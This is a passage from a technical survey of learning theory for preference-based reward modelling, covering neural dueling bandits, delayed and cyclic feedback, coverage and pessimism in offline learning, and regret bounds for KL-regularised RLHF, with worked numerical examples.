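A simpler rule, always comparing the most uncertain pair, has a sounder guarantee. Under this rule, the largest remaining uncertainty never increases and the sum of its squares over T rounds is of order d̃, so the shortfall is of order d̃/(κ√T) in a wide enough network when S is moderate. Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB only on synthetic preferences and left language-model alignment to future work.

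### Exploring in the last layer

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* combines duels with last-layer exploration, which the paper puts at about 28 times as fast as using the whole network's gradients. The learner also divides each comparison's log-likelihood by its estimated variance, μ(1 − μ), so near-certain comparisons count for more. If σₜ² is the true variance in round t, the regret is of order

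√(dT) + d·√(Σσₜ²) + T·d³·Δ^(4/3)/m^(1/6)

where Δ measures how badly the network's predictions fit the true rewards, as for Neural-LinUCB. The paper assumes that Δ stays bounded.

The variance term can't help much because the paper assumes rewards between −1 and 1. With the logistic model, σₜ² then always lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so the second term is between 0.32·d√T and 0.5·d√T. The benefit could be larger with a steeper curve, but a learner that has nearly converged compares similar actions, for which the variance is close to its maximum.

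The larger theoretical advance is reducing the required width from T¹⁴ to T⁶. Logistic loss has no closed-form minimiser, so the obvious bound on the last layer's weights grows as √t. The proof feeds this loose bound back into the analysis to get one that doesn't grow with t, which reduces the width needed. However, the theorem makes the same assumption as Neural-LinUCB about how smoothly the initial gradients vary, and this assumption can fail in very wide networks.

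On three synthetic rewards with five features and five actions, the new algorithms had lower regret than those of Verma and colleagues and two linear methods. In a Statlog test where the better action always won, one version had a reported regret of 0.017 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.199 without the variance weights. Such certain outcomes suit the weighting well, but a logistic model with bounded rewards can't produce them. With 100 features, the average regret on a quadratic reward was still about 6 per round after 10,000 rounds.

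### When answers arrive late

Human raters can take hours or days to answer, and some never do. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each answer arrives within M rounds with a known probability ρ and is otherwise lost. Its algorithm, NDB-DF, counts a missing answer as a loss for the first action and multiplies each win that arrives by 1/ρ to compensate. For example, if the first action wins 60% of the time and ρ = 0.8, wins arrive in 48% of rounds, and dividing 0.48 by 0.8 recovers 0.6.

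The regret is of order M·d̃√T/(ρκ), so with M = 20 and ρ = 0.8 the bound is 25 times as large as without delays. The weighting is questionable because it is valid only if whether an answer arrives doesn't depend on who won, and in that case the learner could leave out the missing answers without causing bias. In the example, this would also reduce the variance of the estimated win rate by about a quarter.

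Even so, NDB-DF had lower regret than a version that left out missing answers, both on synthetic rewards and on 29 tasks of choosing a prompt for a language model. Each task had 500 candidate prompts, and a prompt's reward was its accuracy on 50 validation examples. These tasks are the closest to language-model preference data in the neural dueling papers discussed here, but the rewards did not come from human judgments.

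### When no single reward function fits

All these guarantees assume that one function h explains every comparison. A group of people can violate this even if each member has consistent preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so there is no best answer and regret is undefined.

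A reward model fitted to such data depends on which pairs the learner compared. If the learner has compared only A with B and B with C, it infers odds of 2 to 1 that A beats B and that B beats C. It therefore predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, but A actually wins 33% of the time. A confidence bound on reward differences would not reveal this error, because its proof assumes that h exists.

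Pooling raters can also mislead the learner when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters value A 3 more than B, and 40% value B 6 more than A. On average B is worth 0.6 more, but A wins about 57% of comparisons, so the fitted model assigns A the higher reward.

Verma and colleagues note that their results also hold for curves other than the logistic, as long as preferences are transitive, which rules out cycles. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave models beyond Bradley–Terry to future work.

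If cycles are possible, the learner needs another definition of a good choice. One option is the Borda winner, the action with the highest average win rate against the others. Another is the von Neumann winner, a way of choosing actions at random that wins at least half the time against every action. In the cycle above, it picks each answer with probability 1/3.

The learner can also predict each pair's win probability directly, without first estimating a reward. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022) gave an efficient and optimal algorithm of this kind, which uses online regression much as SquareCB does. It requires the true win probabilities to belong to the function class that the learner fits. However, this approach produces no reward function that could be used to optimise a policy later.

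## From a fitted reward model to an optimised policy

A reward model can be accurate on average over its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Optimisation favours actions with high predicted rewards, including actions whose rewards the model overestimates. If those overestimated actions are rare in the data, the errors barely affect the average. An online learner would try these actions and correct its model, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't, so its guarantees depend on coverage, the extent to which the data include the actions that the final policy will take.

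### One overrated action

Suppose a reference policy π₀ collected the data, and the fitted model is exactly right about two of three actions:

| Action | Probability under π₀ | True mean reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The model's mean squared error under π₀ is 0.001. But the policy that takes the action with the highest predicted reward always picks C and earns nothing, while π₀ earns 0.52 on average. A sample of 1,000 actions from π₀ has a 37% chance of not including C, so the data may not reveal the problem. Making C rarer reduces the average error without improving the chosen policy. So no positive level of average error guarantees low regret by itself.

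A tilted policy is safer at high temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Probability of C | Mean true reward | With a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.523 | 0.524 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 0.541 | 0.590 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 0.150 | 0.672 |

C becomes as likely as B at a temperature of 0.3/log(100), or about 0.065. If C were a thousand times rarer still, the threshold would be about 0.026. Rarity therefore gives little protection, because the threshold depends on it only logarithmically.

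Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π₀ and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, has the same weakness. In the example, it returns C 1% of the time for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) recounts two earlier results. The returned response scores higher than a fresh sample from π₀ under the learned reward with probability n/(n + 1), but its regret can be of order √n·e, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error. A high win rate under the learned reward is therefore not evidence of a good policy.

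The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reward models give high scores to some outputs that people judge poorly, such as repetitive and overly verbose answers. It concludes that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs the policy produces as it is optimised, not only accurate on held-out comparisons. An error can do harm even if it doesn't change which output scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a mediocre predicted reward can slow policy-gradient training if the initial policy produces it more often than the best output.

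### When low error is enough

Let a* be the best action and b the one with the highest prediction. Since ĥ(b) ≥ ĥ(a*), the regret of choosing b is at most

[h(a*) − ĥ(a*)] + [ĥ(b) − h(b)]

The regret bound depends only on the reward model's errors on the actions taken by the best policy and the chosen policy. The model's mean squared error under π₀ is e². If neither policy takes any action more than ω times as often as π₀ does, the mean squared error under either policy is at most ω·e², and the regret is at most 2√ω·e.

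In the example, the policy that always picks C has ω = 1,000, so the bound is 2, which is uninformative. If π₀ had taken every action at least 10% of the time, the same mean squared error of 0.001 would have guaranteed regret of at most 0.2. Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as π₀ does, which is why its regret has a factor of √n.

The learner can't check the condition on the chosen policy in advance, because that policy depends on the model's errors. Without further precautions, the data must cover every policy the learner might choose.

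### Deep networks fitted to comparisons

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* quantifies this argument for a deep ReLU network fitted to N comparisons by maximum likelihood. There are finitely many actions, and a vector of d numbers describes each situation. Each action's reward is a function of this vector with Hölder smoothness β, roughly meaning that it has β bounded derivatives. The squared error of the fitted rewards is of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), up to logarithms and factors that depend on d and β.

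This rate balances approximation error against sampling error. A larger network can approximate the true reward more closely, but its sampling error is roughly proportional to width times depth, divided by √N. In the theorem, the width is fixed at 114(⌊β⌋+1)²·d^(⌊β⌋+1) and the depth grows as N^(d/(2d+4β)), up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, β = 2 and 10,000 comparisons, the prescribed network has about 40,000 layers, each about a million units wide.

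Far smaller networks worked in the paper's experiments, which used ten-dimensional situations, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons. The networks ranged from 4 to 4,096 in width and from 3 to 13 in depth. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and it was close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes.

The regret also depends on how clear the preferences are. The paper's margin condition says that the best action's chance of beating any given alternative is below 1/2 + t in at most a fraction of order t^(α/(1−α)) of situations. A value of α = 0 imposes no condition, and as α approaches 1 close calls disappear. The paper bounds the regret by the squared error to the power 1/(3 − 2α), which gives a rate of

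N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α)))

The inequality from the previous subsection gives a better exponent. Without a margin, the regret is at most √2 times the root of the squared error, so the power is 1/2, where the paper has 1/3. With a margin, one can treat small and large mistakes separately. A mistake that costs less than t can happen only in a situation with a close call, and a costlier mistake requires a large prediction error. Choosing the best t gives a power of 1/(2 − α). For d = 10 and β = 2, halving the regret bound then takes this many times as many comparisons:

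| Margin parameter α | Paper's exponent | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 16,384 |
| 1/2 | 16,384 | 1,448 |
| Close to 1 | 128 | 128 |

Clear preferences therefore help greatly in either analysis. In a second experiment, regret rose as the share of ambiguous comparisons, those with win probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, increased from 10% to 80%.

The paper's coverage condition uses a graph that links two actions if the dataset compares them. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix must be above a positive constant, and the error bound is inversely proportional to that constant. If half of the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C, the eigenvalue is 0.5. If only one comparison in 1,000 involves C, the eigenvalue is about 0.0015, and the error bound is about 330 times as large.

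This condition is too weak, because it counts comparisons over the whole dataset. Suppose raters compare A with B in half of the situations and B with C in the other half. The eigenvalue is still 0.5, but the data contain nothing about C in the first half, so no estimator can learn C's reward there. The theorem needs the graph to be well connected in each kind of situation.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

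A pessimistic learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each action's predicted reward and takes the action with the highest resulting score. This is UCB with the sign of the bonus reversed. In the example, suppose the dataset contains A 899 times, B 100 times and C once, and the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the action's count. The scores of A, B and C are then 0.47, 0.60 and 0, so the learner picks B.

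If each penalty is at least as large as the model's error on that action, a score never exceeds the true reward. The chosen action b then satisfies

h(b) ≥ score(b) ≥ score(a*) ≥ h(a*) − 2·penalty(a*)

The regret is at most twice the penalty on the best action, so the data have to cover only that action and no longer the overrated ones.

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, apply this idea to wide ReLU networks. Their algorithm, NeuraLCB, computes the penalty from the network's gradients as NeuralUCB computes its bonus. It goes through the n logged samples in order, taking one gradient step on each, and returns one of the n resulting policies at random. The coverage assumption is that, in each logged round, the policy that collected the data took the best action with probability at least 1/ω. That policy may have adapted to earlier rewards. The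 stated bound on the expected shortfall is of order

ω·√(d̃/n)

up to logarithms, where d̃ is the effective dimension from the NeuralUCB analysis. The theorem also requires an invertible kernel matrix and a very wide network.

The bound has no term for the size of the reward function, and it can't hold for every bounded reward, although the theorem is stated for all of them. A counterexample is the coin-flip rewards from the first section, with two actions that the logging policy picked equally often, so ω = 2. The theorem allows any large regularisation parameter λ. With λ = n = 10,000, one hidden layer and δ = 0.05, the full bound is about 0.12, but every learner has an expected shortfall of 0.25 on new contexts. The penalty's multiplier in the theorem also shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so at the required widths the learner is almost greedy.

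Using NeuralUCB's bonus as the penalty restores the guarantee. Its confidence bounds give a shortfall of order ω·(√d̃ + S)·√(d̃/n), where S is the norm parameter. If the logged actions don't depend on earlier rewards, the noise is independent given the contexts, and the bound improves to ω·(1 + S)·√(d̃/n). With the worst-case growth of d̃ for ReLU networks, the improved bound falls as n^(−1/(2d)), the same slow rate as SupNN-UCB's bound on average regret.

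In experiments, NeuraLCB outperformed linear and kernel methods on three synthetic rewards and four real datasets. On the real datasets, it also had a much smaller shortfall than a greedy learner with the same training, which supports using a penalty. However, the logged data suited pessimism unusually well because the logging policy took the best action at least 90% of the time. As a result, ω was at most about 1.1 and the other actions were rare.

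### Choosing the queries in advance

A learner that can choose its queries before seeing any rewards can create coverage. For least squares with fixed features, the uncertainty doesn't depend on the observed rewards, so the learner can plan the whole dataset in advance. With ten orthogonal features, dividing n queries equally among them gives a variance of 10/n in each direction, in units of the noise variance. If the data instead come from a reference policy that explores one of these directions only 0.1% of the time, the variance there is 1,000/n, and matching the planned design's variance in that direction takes 100 times as many samples.

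*Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits* (Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt, 2023) extends this approach to kernels, modelling both rewards and policies as functions with bounded RKHS norm. The learner receives noisy rewards for the policies it queries, fits them by ridge regression, and must output a policy that does well under the true reward. Bhatia and colleagues first bound this policy's shortfall and then choose the queries that minimise the bound. The rate depends mainly on how fast the eigenvalues of a linear operator decay. In the special case of Gaussian process bandits with a Matérn kernel, their bounds match or improve on known regret guarantees.

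Planning is harder when a network's features change during training, because the uncertainty then depends on weights the learner doesn't yet know. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the current weights instead. For each comparison, they take the difference between the network's gradients at the two options, then average the outer products of these differences. If the smallest eigenvalue ν of the resulting matrix is positive, the error in the learned weights goes to zero as the number of comparisons n grows, whereas an earlier bound for nonlinear rewards levelled off at a positive constant.

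The bound on the final policy's shortfall is at least of order

(b/(κ√ν))·√(p/n)

for p weights, where b limits the length of the gradients and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Chen and colleagues stress that this needs no limit on the complexity of the reward class, but the number of weights plays that role. The eigenvalues add up to at most 4b², so ν is at most 4b²/p, and with the explicit constants the bound is at least p/(κ√n). For the 84-weight network in their experiment, it can't fall below 0.1 until n is about 11 million.

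The assumptions also exclude most networks of interest. The true reward must belong to the class, the network must be smooth, and its weights must lie in a small ball. A ReLU network always has ν = 0, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. ν is also zero for any network with more weights than there are comparisons.

Choosing comparisons to increase ν still worked well in a test on a simulated running robot. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on 100 comparisons and then added 50 more. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 77% when the added comparisons were random, and to 96% when they were chosen to increase ν.

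### What a KL penalty changes

Developers of language models usually penalise the policy for moving away from π₀. The learner then maximises

J(π) = E_π[h] − τ·KL(π‖π₀)

and the best policy is the one tilted by the true reward h. With this objective, the shortfall from a reward error is quadratic. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, bound the shortfall of the policy tilted by ĥ by E[(ĥ − h)²]/τ. The average is over a policy tilted by some mixture of ĥ and h. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 there costs at most 0.02 at τ = 0.5, compared with up to 0.2 for greedy choice even when coverage is perfect. This happens because J is flat to first order around its maximum.

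The penalty also limits the loss of coverage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when rewards are between 0 and 1, every tilted policy takes each action between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times as often as π₀. The probabilities that any two tilted policies assign to the same action therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/τ).

These two facts nearly complete Wang and colleagues' proof for a learner without any exploration bonus. In each round, the learner fits a function from a finite class F by least squares and samples an action from the resulting tilted policy. The proof has three steps:

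1. With high probability, the current fit's expected squared errors under all past policies add up to a constant times log(|F|T/δ).
2. After t rounds, the average under those policies is this total divided by t. Under any tilted policy, the error is at most e^(2/τ) times larger.
3. Dividing by τ gives the shortfall in round t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

The regret is therefore of order

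(e^(2/τ)/τ)·log T·log(|F|T/δ)

This grows only as log² T, compared with √T for ordinary regret. The same rate holds for comparisons under the logistic model with rewards between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues also give a version for cyclic preferences, where the target is a penalised equilibrium between two players.

The improvement applies to J, which includes a bonus for staying near π₀. The ideal tilted policy's expected reward can be up to τ·log(1/π₀(a*)) below that of the best action a*. To guarantee a reward within ε of the best, the learner therefore has to set τ to about ε/log(1/π₀(a*)). With this τ, a sample complexity of 1/(τε) becomes 1/ε² again, up to the logarithm. The factor e^(2/τ) is then 10²⁰ if π₀ takes the best action 10% of the time and ε = 0.1.

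Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the change of rate exactly for finitely many situations and actions. Suppose there are N situations and K actions, and the best tilted policy takes no action more than ω times as often as π₀. With n samples from π₀, the optimal shortfall is, up to logarithms,

- NKω/(τn) if τ is at least √(NKω/n)
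- √(NKω/n) if τ is smaller

With NKω = 100 and n = 10,000, the rate changes at τ = 0.1, where both expressions equal 0.1. At τ = 1 the shortfall is 0.01. These rates don't rely on similarity between situations, so they don't measure what a network gains by generalising.

### Which complexity measures remain

For richer reward classes, the bounds keep a measure of the size of the class and a measure of coverage. This table gives the shortfall after n samples, averaged over rounds for the online methods, without constants and logarithms of n:

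| Data | Policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from π₀ | Tilted by the fitted reward | e^(1/τ)·log\|F\|/(τn) |
| Fixed, from π₀ | Tilted by the fit minus a penalty (KL-PCB) | D²·log\|F\|/(τn) |
| Online | Tilted by the fitted reward | e^(2/τ)·log\|F\|/(τn) |
| Online | Tilted by the fit plus a bonus (KL-UCB) | d_E·log\|F\|/(τn) |

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced KL-UCB and proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this objective without a coverage assumption. The bound avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ but contains the eluder dimension d_E, which can be exponential in the input dimension even for a single ReLU unit.

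*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces KL-PCB. Its coverage measure D² compares how far two functions in the class can differ on an action with their average difference under π₀, and averages this ratio over the actions of the best tilted policy. In the three-action example at τ = 0.05, D² is about 8.7 if the class contains all reward functions, while e^(1/τ) is about 485 million. Pessimism therefore matters most at low temperatures. The paper's lower bound also shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with the KL penalty.

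D² can still be large for networks. For the ReLU unit with an offset of 0.9 in ten dimensions and π₀ uniform on the sphere, D² is at least 6,250, because for any action the class contains two functions that differ by 0.1 at that action but agree on nearly all of the sphere.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a 1/ε sample complexity with no coverage condition for a family of other penalties. The family includes the chi-squared divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily for favouring rare actions. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, again using pessimism and assuming coverage of the best policy.

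The other factor, log|F|, appears in all four rows. For a network with p bounded weights, the grid argument used for SquareCB makes it about p, up to a logarithmic factor. That is manageable for small networks, but for a reward model with a billion weights, the bounds are uninformative until there are billions of samples. Counting functions by their norm under the ReLU kernel doesn't restore the fast rate, because the logarithm of the grid's size then grows as a power of the accuracy required.

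The bounds also assume that the learner finds the best fit in the class, unlike the earlier analysis of the single-index reward model, which follows gradient descent in the first layer.

### What active exploration adds

A fixed temperature limits how much exploration can help. The target policy takes any action at most e^(1/τ) times as often as π₀, so sampling from the target reduces the time needed to observe a useful action by at most that factor, which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The table's bound for greedy online sampling is worse than the one for fixed data from π₀, because the proof does not use the fact that the policy improves. The online learner still has an advantage in regret, because a learner that first collected data from π₀ and then committed to one policy would lose reward throughout the collection phase and have regret of order √T.

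Online sampling corrects overrated actions quickly but underrated actions slowly. In the three-action example at τ = 0.05, the tilted policy picks the overrated action C in 78% of rounds, so a few observations would expose the error. If the model instead predicts 0.2 for B and is right about A and C, the tilted policy picks B about once in 3,600 rounds, while π₀ picks it once in ten. The learner would then collect better data by continuing to follow π₀. Wu and colleagues' algorithm for comparisons partly avoids this problem by always drawing the second action from π₀.

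Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB in a small simulation with three contexts, three actions and a class of five functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at high and moderate temperatures. As the temperature τ was lowered towards 0.0005, greedy sampling tended to stay on poor actions, and KL-UCB did better.
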